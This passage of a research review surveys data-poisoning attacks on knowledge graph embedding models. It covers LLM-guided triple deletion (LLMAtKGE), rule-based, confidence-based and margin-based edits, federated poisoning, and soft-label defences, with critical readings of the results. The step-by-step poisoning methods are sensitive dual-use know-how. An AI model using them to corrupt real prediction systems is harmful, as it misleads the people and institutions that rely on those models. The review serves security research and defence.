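Text similarity can also mislead an attacker. *LLMAtKGE* gives the example of the 20th United States Congress, whose text vector is closest to that of the 21st Congress rather than to those of its members. A fact about one of those members might well be more useful to the attacker.

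### Asking a large language model

PLM-Attack selects a triple without giving a reason. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues ask a large language model to choose the triple and explain its choice. They have no labelled examples of successful attacks to train it on, so they set the task as a multiple-choice question. For a deletion, the method works as follows:

1. It collects the training triples that share an entity with the target.

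2. A filter based on Llama 3.1 8B turns the target and each candidate into a vector and keeps the candidates most similar to the target. The researchers tried keeping 3, 5 or 10 on WN18RR and 5, 10 or 30 on FB15k-237.

3. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, receives the remaining candidates as a numbered list. The prompt asks which one to delete so that a KGE model can no longer predict the target. It can also include a solved example and descriptions of the entities.

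4. The model reasons about the options and returns a number.

The filter is needed because a long list may not fit into the language model's input, and because too many options make it harder for the model to choose. To improve the filter, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to classify triples as true or false. They also gave it information about the graph's structure. Starting with a TransE vector for every entity, they repeatedly mixed each vector with those of its neighbours. After one round, Karl's vector contains some information about Acc, and after two rounds, about the account's owner. A small network combines the results of the rounds and passes them to Llama along with the text.

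Fine-tuning took about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237, on a machine with five graphics cards. The attack never uses the victim's vectors, but it needs far more computing power than the rule attack.

For the target (feverish, derivationally_related_form, pyrexia), Qwen chose to delete the reverse triple. Its stated reason was that the two directions reinforce each other, so removing one would make the victim model less confident in the other. It then rejected each remaining candidate. It objected to (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom), misreading it to mean that pyrexia is the broader term. In WordNet, the triple means that symptom is the broader term, which is correct.

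The mistake did no harm here, but it shows the limits of such an explanation. Qwen has no access to the victim model, so its explanation of what that model relies on is a guess. The guess may be right and the reasons easy to follow, but retraining the victim model tests only the choice of triple, not the explanation. Li and colleagues support the explanations with case studies.

In another case, with the target (throbbing, derivationally_related_form, throb), Qwen went back and forth between the reverse triple and a candidate that looked identical to the target, and wrote, "I'm really confused now." This is probably because WordNet has separate entries for "throb" as a noun and as a verb, which look the same when the prompt gives only their names. A KGE model or a rule learner would not confuse them, because it works with the entries themselves.

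To add a false triple, the method copies the influential triple and replaces one entity. The candidate replacements are two or three hops from the target's entities. The method ranks them by three measures of network centrality, and Qwen chooses from the combined top entities. In the pyrexia example, it chose "unfitness" on the grounds that the word relates to being unwell but belongs with the adjective "unfit". The resulting triple, (unfitness, derivationally_related_form, feverish), is false, but the relation can link a noun to an adjective.

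### Does it match the white-box attacks?

Li and colleagues compared their method with PLM-Attack, the rule attack and two white-box attacks on the same targets, with one edit per target. Every target was a test triple that all four KGE models ranked first. The next table gives the targets' MRR after deletions.

| Deletion chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
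| WN18RR, direct attack (white-box) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| WN18RR, influence function (white-box) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| WN18RR, rules | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| WN18RR, PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| WN18RR, large language model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, random | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| FB15k-237, direct attack (white-box) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
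| FB15k-237, influence function (white-box) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237, rules | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, PLM-Attack | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, large language model | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On WN18RR, the large language model attack lowers MRR the most for the three multiplicative models, but against TransE it is weaker than the rule-based attack and both white-box attacks. On FB15k-237, it ties with the better white-box attack against ConvE and is slightly weaker against the other three models. PLM-Attack does more damage than the large language model to DistMult and ComplEx on this dataset.

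The results for additions are also mixed.

| Addition chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, better white-box attack | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| WN18RR, rules | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| WN18RR, PLM-Attack | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| WN18RR, large language model | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237, random | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
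| FB15k-237, better white-box attack | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| FB15k-237, rules | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| FB15k-237, PLM-Attack | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| FB15k-237, large language model | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The rules, which deliberately add nonsense, work better than the language model's more careful choices against DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, the only large effect comes from the language model's attack on TransE, which gives 0.65, compared with 0.74 for a random addition.

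Across both tables, the language model's attack results in a lower MRR than the better of the two white-box attacks in 8 of 16 comparisons, the same MRR in one and a higher MRR in 7. It would be about as effective as a white-box attack if the baselines were the right ones.

The "influence function" row may be mislabelled and actually report a feature comparison. It lists 0.86 for ConvE on WN18RR, but in the 2021 test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the influence function brought ConvE down to 0.22, while the feature comparison by cosine scored 0.87. The 2021 cosine result is also closer to the new row on TransE. Either way, the table has no white-box attack that works well against ConvE on WN18RR, though the gradient scores reached between 0.17 and 0.25 in 2021. The language model's 0.14 is probably about as good as those scores, but the tests used different targets, so it is impossible to say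 whether it is better.

The language model's WN18RR row combines two versions of the attack. The figures for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE come from prompts without entity descriptions, and the TransE figure comes from prompts with them. Without descriptions, TransE's MRR is 0.73, the same as for random deletions. With descriptions, the three multiplicative models have MRRs of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.16, so the descriptions weaken the attack on those models only slightly. But an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model has to pick one version in advance.

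The number of candidates also affects the results on FB15k-237. When the filter kept only five, DistMult and ComplEx both had an MRR of 0.70, slightly higher than after random deletions. The figures in the table are for ten candidates.

The evaluation is a bigger problem with Li and colleagues' FB15k-237 results. Random deletions leave DistMult with an MRR of 0.66, as in the 2021 test, whereas Betz and colleagues measured 0.869 once they kept the filter fixed. The rule attack shows a similar gap, with 0.63 here and 0.822 in its original test. Li and colleagues therefore probably used the older procedure, in which the filter changes. They also give no result for retraining alone and no error bars, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between the methods mean very little.

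### How much does the language model contribute?

The solved example in the WN18RR prompt may explain some of the success on that graph. Its target links "telephone" to "call" through the relation verb_group, and the explanation recommends deleting the reverse triple because KGE models rely heavily on such symmetric evidence. The prompt therefore tells Qwen which kind of fact to look for. (In the printed version, the explanation picks option 1, the reverse, but the answer field says 3, which may be a typing error.)

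Qwen's attack also worked well without the example or the descriptions, leaving DistMult with an MRR of 0.24. Adding only the example lowered the MRR to 0.21, but adding only the descriptions weakened the attack, with an MRR of 0.32.

In the pyrexia case, the fine-tuned filter had already ranked the reverse triple first, so Qwen only had to choose the top candidate. A useful baseline would be a program that deletes the target's reverse whenever the graph contains it and otherwise deletes a random neighbour. It would take a few lines of code and need no training or text. If it did as well as the language model on WN18RR, the more elaborate methods would be justified only if they did better on targets without a reverse.

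### What hiding the model would protect

On WN18RR, attacks based on rules, text and gradients all lower the MRR of the multiplicative models to roughly the same level with a single deletion. They probably delete many of the same triples, since so many of the targets have a reverse triple in the training graph. Similar MRRs do not prove this, because different deletions could have the same effect. Counting how often two methods choose the same triple would be better evidence.

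If they do choose the same triples, keeping the model's vectors and design secret protects very little on a graph of this kind, and the defender would need to protect the graph itself. The rule attack needs access to enough of the graph to learn reliable rules, and to the facts that support the target. An attacker who could see only Karl's record might still recognise the deposit as incriminating, but could not measure how often such deposits connect colleagues.

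Replacing the names in a public graph with code numbers would remove the text that PLM-Attack and the language model rely on, but it would not stop the rule attack if the attacker could still work out which code stood for Karl.

The results on FB15k-237 are much weaker evidence of how much hiding the parameters protects a model, because neither the rule-based nor the white-box attacks do much damage on that dataset. The tests also allow only one edit per target. When several facts support the same prediction, an attacker would need to delete several of them together, and access to the model might then help in choosing which ones.

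The experiments also give the attacker information that a real outsider would lack. The researchers chose targets that the victim model already ranked first, which they could know only by looking at its output. Karl can guess that the bank's model might connect him to Joe, but without querying it he can't tell how high Joe ranks, or whether there is any prediction to attack.

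## Attacks on a model's overall accuracy

Karl knows which fact he wants to hide, but someone who wants to spoil a shop's recommendations usually doesn't know which facts to target, because nobody knows which pairs of customer and product will come up when the model learns its embeddings. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider targeted attacks impractical. They add that an attack computed from one model's vectors may reveal more about that model than about the graph.

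An untargeted attacker tries to lower a model's overall accuracy and chooses edits to the training graph without seeing the test triples. Researchers measure the damage as the fall in MRR or Hits@10 over the whole test set. The number of edits allowed is usually a share of the training triples. Zhao and colleagues tried 5% to 25% and give their main results for 10%, which is about 27,000 triples in FB15k-237 and 8,700 in WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues edited about 100 triples in their targeted tests.

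Retraining alone should hardly change average accuracy over a full test set, but randomly removing a tenth of the training data will make almost any model worse. An untargeted attack therefore has to do more damage than the same number of random edits.

### Deleting facts that follow from rules

Zhao and colleagues choose their edits with a rule learner called NCRL, which takes random walks through the graph and trains a neural network to predict which relation connects the two ends of each path. The network's attention score serves as the rule's confidence. A typical rule has two conditions:

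If X born_in Z and Z located_in Y, then X born_in Y.

For each relation, the attacker keeps the 50 most confident rules that predict it and finds the triples in the graph that those rules predict. The attacker then combines the confidences of the rules that predict each triple into one influence score and deletes the triples with the highest scores.

This attack deletes a rule's conclusion, whereas the targeted rule attack of Betz and colleagues deletes one of its conditions. If the graph records that Zoe Saldana was born in a certain town and that the town is in the USA, the attacker deletes (Zoe Saldana, born_in, USA). The deleted fact still follows from the other two, but the model has one fewer example of the rule to learn from. Suppose the graph gives the town of birth for 100 people and also the country for 80 of them. If the attacker deletes 60 of those 80 facts, the rule holds in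 the graph for only 20 of the 100 people, which gives the model much less evidence for it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the confidences by taking their mean or maximum, but don't say which they used. The choice can change which triple scores higher. If three rules, each with a confidence of 0.4, predict one triple and a single rule with a confidence of 0.9 predicts another, the second triple has the higher maximum. The first has the higher mean over the whole rule set, because its confidences add up to 1.2.

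### Adding facts that follow from broken rules

To add false triples, the attacker starts with the ten least confident rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing the relation in one condition. A random replacement often produces a rule that never applies. For example, "X born_in Z and Z has_job Y" would require Z to be both a place and a person. The attacker instead picks the relation r′ that most often occurs with the original relation r:

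cor(r → r′) = (entities that have both r and r′) / (entities that have r)

The attacker then applies the broken rules to the graph and adds a sample of the triples they predict. One such rule might be that people were born in the country where they studied, which could produce (James Cameron, born_in, USA). This triple is false because Cameron was born in Canada. But many people do study in the country where they were born, so a broken rule can also add true facts. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a check that the added triples are false.

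On WN18RR, carefully chosen replacements lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.393 to 0.244, whereas random replacements did not lower it (0.399).

### Embeddings, graph networks and rule learners

Zhao and colleagues attacked three types of model. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx learn a separate vector for each entity. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector partly from those of its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and use them to infer missing facts. The tables show the MRR on the full test set for attacks with a budget of 10%.

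| FB15k-237 | No attack | Random deletion | Deletion by rules | Random addition | Addition by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| ComplEx | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.276 | 0.259 |
| R-GCN | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
| CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
| RNNLogic | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.324 |
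| NCRL | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.362 | 0.344 |

| WN18RR | No attack | Random deletion | Deletion by rules | Random addition | Addition by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.333 |
| R-GCN | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
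| RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.394 |
| NCRL | 0.235 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.214 | 0.186 |

Most of the damage that deletions do to the embedding models and graph networks comes from losing a tenth of the graph, whichever triples the attacker picks. On WN18RR, random deletions cause between two thirds and four fifths of the drop. On FB15k-237, random deletions lower the MRR of both graph networks more than rule-based deletions do, but rule-based deletions lower Hits@10 slightly more.

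The choice of triples affects RNNLogic most. Its MRR on WN18RR falls by 29% according to the paper's table, but by 21% according to the text. This makes sense because the attack removes the examples RNNLogic learns its rules from.

The results for NCRL are harder to interpret. On FB15k-237, deletions lower its Hits@10 from 0.541 to 0.484 if the attacker also uses NCRL to find the rules. If the attacker uses RNNLogic instead, NCRL's Hits@10 rises to 0.561. The damage may therefore depend on the attacker and the victim using the same program. On WN18RR, deletions raise NCRL's MRR.

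Zhao and colleagues conclude that rule-based methods generally resist deletions on WN18RR better than the other two types. But that category combines RNNLogic, which lost 31% of its Hits@10, with NCRL, which lost none. At a budget of 10%, the rule-based average is no better than the embedding models' average.

Adding triples affects the three types of model differently. On WN18RR, false triples from broken rules lower DistMult's MRR by 38% and ComplEx's by 26%, but their Hits@10 falls by only 10% and 6%. Many correct answers therefore fall from the top places but stay in the top ten. Additions barely affect the graph networks, perhaps because one false neighbour has little weight among several true ones. These networks depend more on having enough neighbours, and R-GCN's performance falls sharply as more triples are deleted.

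TransE is unusual because additions hurt it more than deletions do on FB15k-237. Zhao and colleagues found that its vectors for related relations, such as those about films, were less similar to one another after the additions. However, random additions lowered its MRR just as much, so the broken rules are not needed to explain the drop.

### Choosing triples by the model's confidence

The rule attack takes time to learn its rules and works only if the graph has useful ones. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues, from the Data Science Group (DICE) at Paderborn University, instead use the victim model's confidence scores, which the attacker gets by querying a prediction service. The attack has four steps:

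1. The attacker gets a score for every training triple and sorts the triples from lowest to highest.

2. The attacker divides the list into ten equal bins.

3. The attacker draws triples at random from one bin, up to a budget of 2%, 4% or 6% of the training graph.

4. In each of these triples, the attacker replaces the subject, relation or object with a random one from the same graph.

Each edit replaces a true triple with a false one, so the graph stays the same size. The experiments used scores from a separately trained model instead of a real prediction service. As a control, Memariani and colleagues used the method from *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which makes the same kind of edit to triples drawn from the whole graph.

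They tested the attack on FB15k-237, WN18RR, KINSHIP (family ties), UMLS (medical terms) and NELL-995-h100 (facts extracted by a program). The average entity appears in about 164 training triples in KINSHIP and 77 in UMLS, but in fewer than five in NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR.

The next table gives the percentage fall in MRR, averaged over eight models, with the result of random edits in brackets.

| Graph | 2% edited | 4% edited | 6% edited |
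|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 5.8 (3.3) | 9.9 (6.5) | 13.4 (9.1) |
| UMLS | 6.7 (4.7) | 11.4 (9.1) | 15.5 (13.5) |
| FB15k-237 | 5.4 (2.6) | 6.7 (5.0) | 9.2 (6.3) |
| NELL-995-h100 | 7.1 (2.1) | 9.8 (4.6) | 12.2 (6.9) |
| WN18RR | 10.3 (3.7) | 13.7 (9.1) | 19.4 (13.7) |

The results for individual models at 6% vary more. TransH refines TransE, RotatE treats a relation as a rotation, and MuRE combines translation with a relation-specific transformation. DualE, QMult and Keci use number systems that extend the complex numbers.

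| Model | KINSHIP | UMLS | FB15k-237 | NELL-995-h100 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 20.6 (5.9) | 12.4 (9.1) | 6.3 (4.4) | 15.0 (11.5) | 13.8 (10.2) |
| DistMult | 13.3 (8.4) | 16.5 (14.7) | 12.4 (8.2) | 11.9 (2.9) | 13.5 (12.2) |
| ComplEx | 12.5 (9.8) | 16.9 (14.9) | 11.8 (6.6) | 13.9 (6.3) | 25.8 (17.2) |
| DualE | 13.1 (11.1) | 19.0 (15.9) | 8.8 (5.5) | 11.7 (4.3) | 44.5 (30.9) |
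| QMult | 14.1 (10.1) | 18.6 (15.3) | 7.7 (5.1) | 12.9 (8.1) | 13.8 (11.1) |
| Keci | 13.3 (11.7) | 16.0 (13.1) | 11.8 (9.3) | 13.5 (7.0) | 13.0 (7.9) |
| RotatE | 8.5 (6.5) | 6.3 (10.1) | 4.9 (4.5) | 9.0 (5.2) | 14.6 (6.9) |
| MuRE | 11.8 (9.3) | 18.0 (15.1) | 9.9 (7.0) | 9.3 (9.6) | 16.5 (13.5) |

These figures overstate what an attacker could expect, because each one comes from whichever of the ten bins did the most damage on the test set. Random edits draw about equally from all ten bins, so their effect should be close to the average bin's. The most damaging bin would usually beat random edits even if the scores contained no useful information. For example, if training noise alone made the bins' results vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the most damaging bin would be about 1.5 points above the average, while the attack's average advantage on UMLS is only about two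 points.

Some of the results are very noisy. DualE lost 38% on WN18RR with 2% of the triples edited but only 32% with 4%. Random edits also did more damage than the best bin in 5 of the 120 comparisons.

Still, the scores probably contain some useful information. Memariani and colleagues trained each model with six random seeds and compared every bin with random edits. On KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, the bins that did significantly more damage than random edits were mostly in the upper half of the scores, whereas chance alone would have spread them more evenly. On the two sparse graphs, lower-scoring bins tended to do more damage.

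Memariani and colleagues suggest that the damage from editing a triple depends on how well the model has learned it and how many other facts support it. In a dense graph, the model has barely learned the lowest-scoring triples, and many other facts support the highest-scoring ones, so editing triples between these extremes does the most damage. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of only a few facts about an entity, so losing it matters more.

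An attacker could use this pattern to choose a bin, since anyone with the graph can measure its density. But Memariani and colleagues didn't test a rule for choosing the bin in advance. They also didn't compare their attack with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose code was not public.

### Measuring the margin over rival answers

Comparing raw scores across queries can be misleading because each query has its own range. Suppose (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) scores 6 while the strongest rival countries score about 7, and (Karl, deposits, Acc) scores 4 while its strongest rivals score about 1. The first triple has the higher score, but the second is a much more confident prediction because it far outscores its rivals.

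Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, correct for this by subtracting the rivals' score:

margin(s, r, o) = f(s, r, o) − b(s, r)

Here b(s, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores of all entities that the training graph does not list as answers to (s, r, ?). In the example, the margins are −1 and 3.

A triple with a positive margin can still score below some rivals. About 1% of rivals score above the boundary, which is roughly 145 entities in FB15k-237, so a triple with a margin just above zero could rank around 146th.

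Memariani and colleagues sorted the training triples by margin and deleted triples from one of five regions (the lowest, the highest and three in between). For additions, they kept a training triple's subject and relation and chose a new object from one of five similar regions. They also made random edits for comparison. The table gives the largest percentage fall in MRR from any of these six strategies with a budget of 10%, first for deletions and then for additions. CoDEx-S is a small graph of general facts.

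| Graph | DistMult | ComplEx | Keci | MuRE | TransH | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 10.8 / 4.6 | 18.2 / 12.1 | 14.1 / 3.7 | 10.5 / 4.0 | 11.1 / 6.2 | 10.0 / 7.1 |
| KINSHIP | 12.8 / 7.2 | 19.6 / 7.0 | 17.9 / 6.5 | 15.8 / 8.1 | 14.6 / 5.8 | 13.3 / 0.1 |
| UMLS | 24.7 / 7.3 | 23.5 / 4.2 | 23.6 / 7.3 | 23.6 / 2.5 | 23.3 / 5.7 | 18.6 / 5.3 |
| FB15k-237 | 17.1 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 6.0 | 60.9 / 9.4 | 14.0 / 5.7 | 7.1 / 3.5 | 18.0 / 1.7 |
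| CoDEx-S | 15.3 / 0.1 | 18.1 / 6.3 | 19.1 / 7.2 | 17.7 / 5.7 | 16.2 / 3.5 | 17.0 / 6.8 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 12.9 / 10.3 | 12.0 / 6.0 | 11.5 / 12.1 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 11.6 / 10.7 | 13.7 / 3.1 |
| WN18RR | 17.9 / 3.6 | 22.3 / 1.5 | 37.3 / 9.0 | 21.5 / 12.1 | 14.7 / 14.2 | 18.1 / 4.9 |

Deletions do more damage than additions in all but one case. Density alone doesn't determine how fragile a graph is. UMLS is one of the densest graphs but the most consistently fragile, with every model losing at least 18% of its MRR. NELL-995-h100 is almost as sparse as WN18RR, but models lose much less MRR on it.

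Keci has the two largest losses, but its results are erratic. On FB15k-237, it lost 24% of its MRR with 6% of the triples deleted, 12% with 8% deleted and 61% with 10% deleted. The 5,082 experiments amount to one training run for each setting, so the 61% loss may come from a run that went badly. The same loss of 60.9% appears in a second set of results, where margins were measured differently, which suggests it came from the random deletions common to both.

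Large margins don't seem to protect a model. DistMult's average margin is 13.4 on WN18RR and 0.86 on KINSHIP, yet deletions reduced its accuracy more on WN18RR. RotatE's average margin is negative on six of the seven graphs, but it lost less accuracy than any other model on four of the five graphs in the score-based test at 6%.

Memariani and colleagues report that the most damaging deletions usually came from the middle regions and rarely from random deletion. The rarity of random deletion is weak evidence that margins help, because by chance alone, random deletion would be the most damaging of the six strategies only one time in six, and one of the three middle regions would be the most damaging half the time.

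The evidence for additions is stronger because it is more consistent. Adding false triples with the lowest margins generally did the most damage, and adding those with the highest margins most often improved the model. For example, adding 10% more triples raised DistMult's MRR on CoDEx-S by up to 11.4%. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so some of the high-margin additions were probably true facts.

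This casts doubt on a proposal in *When Confidence Turns Against You* that future attacks add false triples the model scores highly. Such triples would be harder to spot, but they might make the model more accurate.

Hiding the scores may not protect the model either. In the second set of results, Memariani and colleagues chose edits without the victim's scores, by averaging each triple's margin rank over several other models. The damage was broadly similar, though on WN18RR it was greater for DistMult, which lost 30.6% of its MRR after deletions, compared with 17.9% when the attacker used DistMult's own scores.

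### Soft labels as a defence

If a graph may contain false facts, training could treat each fact as probable rather than certain. Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*. Ordinary binary cross-entropy uses hard labels, 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one. Label smoothing replaces them with soft labels such as 0.95 and 0.05.

If the model gives a triple the probability p and its label is y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the triple's score is p − y. With a label of 1, training keeps raising the score because p never quite reaches 1. With a label of 0.95, training raises the score only until p reaches 0.95, at a score of about 2.9, and lowers any higher score. A false fact added by an attacker can still mislead the model, but the lower label keeps training from raising its score without limit.

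Memariani and colleagues also tested label relaxation, which accepts any set of probabilities close enough to the original label. Other versions adjust the amount of smoothing during training based on the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. They add smoothing when the model seems to be getting overconfident and reduce it when it seems to be generalising better.

The experiments covered six models and five graphs, with random noise in up to 64% of the triples. Soft labels gave a significantly higher MRR than hard labels in 41 of 48 groups of results and no significant improvement in the other seven. Searching for the best fixed amount of smoothing helped but took 50 training runs for each combination of model and graph. Memariani and colleagues found that adaptive smoothing worked better and took less computation.

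The count of 41 favors soft labels because the researchers tried seven soft-label methods against one hard-label baseline, and any single method may not have won in all 41 groups. The noise levels also started at zero, and a gain on a clean graph would show that smoothing improves training in general, not that it resists attacks.

The false triples in these tests were random, so the results don't show how well soft labels would work against triples chosen by an attacker. Memariani and colleagues leave errors with more structure to future work. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes another defence, which adds denoising to the model to make it less sensitive to disturbances in its embeddings.

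Soft labels help less against deletions, which usually do more damage than additions. They can keep a model from becoming overconfident in the remaining facts, but they can't restore the deleted ones.

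## What each attack assumes, and how realistic that is

An attack on a KGE model matters in practice only if someone could carry it out. The table describes each attack using the five questions that define an attacker. It also covers two attacks designed for special conditions. Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, limited how suspicious the added facts could look. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, attacked models that several organisations train together.

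| Attack | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Edits | Budget in the main tests | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Zhang and colleagues | lower a chosen fact | embeddings | delete or add | 1–8 per target | few edits |
| Indirect, Zhang and colleagues | lower a chosen fact | embeddings | delete or add, near the target | 5–60 per target | edits harder to trace |
| CRIAGE | lower a chosen fact or raise its rival | embeddings, loss, training data | delete or add | 1 per target | none |
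| Influence scores, Bhardwaj and colleagues | lower a chosen fact | embeddings, sometimes gradients | delete or add | 1 per target | none |
| Gradient rollback | lower a chosen fact | embeddings, training record | delete | 1 per target | none |
| Decoys, Bhardwaj and colleagues | raise a rival | embeddings | add | 2 or 4 per target | none |
| Risk-limited, Banerjee and colleagues | lower a chosen fact | scores, by query | add | a limit on risk | risk budget |
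| Rules, Betz and colleagues | lower a chosen fact | none | delete or add | 1 per target | none |
| *MaSS* | raise a chosen false fact | none | add | a path of facts per target | believable facts, normal accuracy |
| PLM-Attack | lower a chosen fact | none | delete or add | 1 per target | none |
| *LLMAtKGE* | lower a chosen fact | none | delete or add | 1 per target | none |
| Federated, Zhou and colleagues | raise a chosen false fact | shared embeddings | send false embeddings | updates over many rounds | normal accuracy |
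| Rules, Zhao and colleagues | lower overall accuracy | none | delete or add | 10% of triples | none |
| Confidence scores, Memariani and colleagues | lower overall accuracy | scores, by query | replace | 2–6% of triples | few edits |
| *Mind The Margins* | lower overall accuracy | scores, or other models' scores | delete or add | up to 10% of triples | none |

### Reading the embeddings, or copying the model

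A bank has no reason to show Karl its model's embeddings, so white-box attacks are more realistic for an employee or someone who has stolen the model than for a customer. For public graphs, research groups and companies sometimes publish trained embeddings. Anyone who downloads them can compare the features of triples, and can usually compute gradients too if the publisher names the loss. But an attacker's edits to the graph affect people who use the published embeddings only when the publisher releases a newly trained version.

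Other services keep the embeddings private but return a score with each answer, and Memariani and colleagues assume this kind of access. Their attack needs a score for every training triple, about 272,000 on FB15k-237, and the scores must be comparable across queries. Passing all the scores through a sigmoid would not hinder the attacker, because it preserves their order. Normalizing each query's scores to add up to 1 would change the order across queries, but it would also reveal how far each triple outscores the alternatives, which is close to the margin used in *Mind The Margins*.

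An attacker who has only the training graph can train a substitute model and choose edits with that. The white-box results suggest that this could work well if the attacker knows the victim's design. In those tests, the researchers choose edits using one trained model and then train a new one from scratch, so the edits already have to carry over from one training run to another. A substitute with the same design and settings is one more such run. (The argument is weaker where researchers fixed the random seeds, as Lawrence and colleagues did, because both runs then start from the same vectors.)

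The evidence is less direct for attackers who don't know the victim model's design. *LLMAtKGE* used the same targets for all four victim models and chose its deletions without using any of those models. On WN18RR, without entity descriptions in the prompt, the deletions badly damaged all three multiplicative models but hurt TransE no more than random deletions did. Facts that matter to one multiplicative model therefore seem to matter to the others, but not necessarily to TransE. An attacker who trained DistMult as a substitute might do well against ComplEx but badly against TransE.

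*Mind The Margins* provides some evidence that substitute models work in untargeted attacks, since edits chosen using other models' margins did roughly as much damage as edits chosen using the victim's own. Memariani and colleagues used a separately trained model in their attack on confidence scores, but only to stand in for the victim's prediction service, so their results do not clearly test whether one model's scores help in attacking another.

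The attacker may not have the whole graph either. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) presents an attack that works from a surrogate graph. It first optimises the embeddings that the false facts should produce. Then, for each entity v in those facts, it tries every relation r and every other entity v′ in the surrogate graph, and gives each combination a fitness of

−Δ(ψᵣ(φᵥ), φᵥ′)

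where φᵥ is the optimised embedding, ψᵣ is the relation's learned operator and Δ is a distance. The attacker adds the fittest facts, up to the budget. This is close to the approach of Zhang and colleagues, who also decided where a vector should go before looking for facts to move it there.

The attack checks whether each fact is plausible, which the earlier attack did not. It keeps a fact only if the graph contains the same relation between entities of the same two categories. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, brickerbot) passes because launch-by tends to link attacks to malware. The check would reject a triple that makes Stanley Kubrick the religion of Agnosticism. It takes the attacker very little effort, so the implausible facts that many of the other attacks add are probably an avoidable weakness.

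### Training a model with a dishonest partner

Federated training lets several organisations build a model together without sharing their data. In FedE, the first framework of this kind for knowledge graphs, each participant trains embeddings on its own graph and sends only the entity vectors to a server. The server combines them and returns the result for the next round. If three banks took part, each would keep its own records about Karl and receive a vector for him that reflected all three banks' records.

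A dishonest bank would therefore get some white-box access just by taking part. It could read the shared vectors in every round and alter them by sending false ones, but it could not see or edit the other banks' graphs.

*Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which one participant in federated training tests whether another holds a particular triple. The attacker reverses the vector of the triple's object, which raises the triple's score to s₁. The score works like a distance, so a higher one means a worse fit. If the victim has the triple, its training pulls the vector back over the next few rounds, and the score falls to s₂. The attacker concludes that the victim has the triple if s₁/s₂ exceeds a threshold.

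For example, take a TransE model with one-number vectors in which Karl plus deposits equals 3 and Acc is also 3. The attacker sends −3 for Acc, so the distance is 6. If another bank has recorded the deposit, training might bring Acc back to 2, which reduces the distance to 1. The ratio of the old distance to the new one is then 6. If no bank has recorded it, Acc might return only to −1, which leaves a distance of 4 and a ratio of 1.5. Other facts about the account also affect its vector, so the attacker has to tune the threshold for the ratio.

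Zhou and colleagues went further and made a victim's model predict false facts of the attacker's choice. They describe their work as the first to systematise the risks of poisoning in this setting. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker infers which of the relations of interest occur in the victim's graph. Without this step, the attacker would not know which false facts the victim's model could express.

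2. The attacker creates poisoned data using those relations and trains a "shadow" model on it locally.

3. In each round, the attacker adjusts the shadow model and sends the server an update based on it. The server mixes this into the shared vectors, which the victim then downloads and uses.

*LLMAtKGE* describes one version of the attack for a dishonest participant and another for a dishonest server. The attack is easier for the server, because it combines the participants' contributions and no honest participant can dilute its changes.

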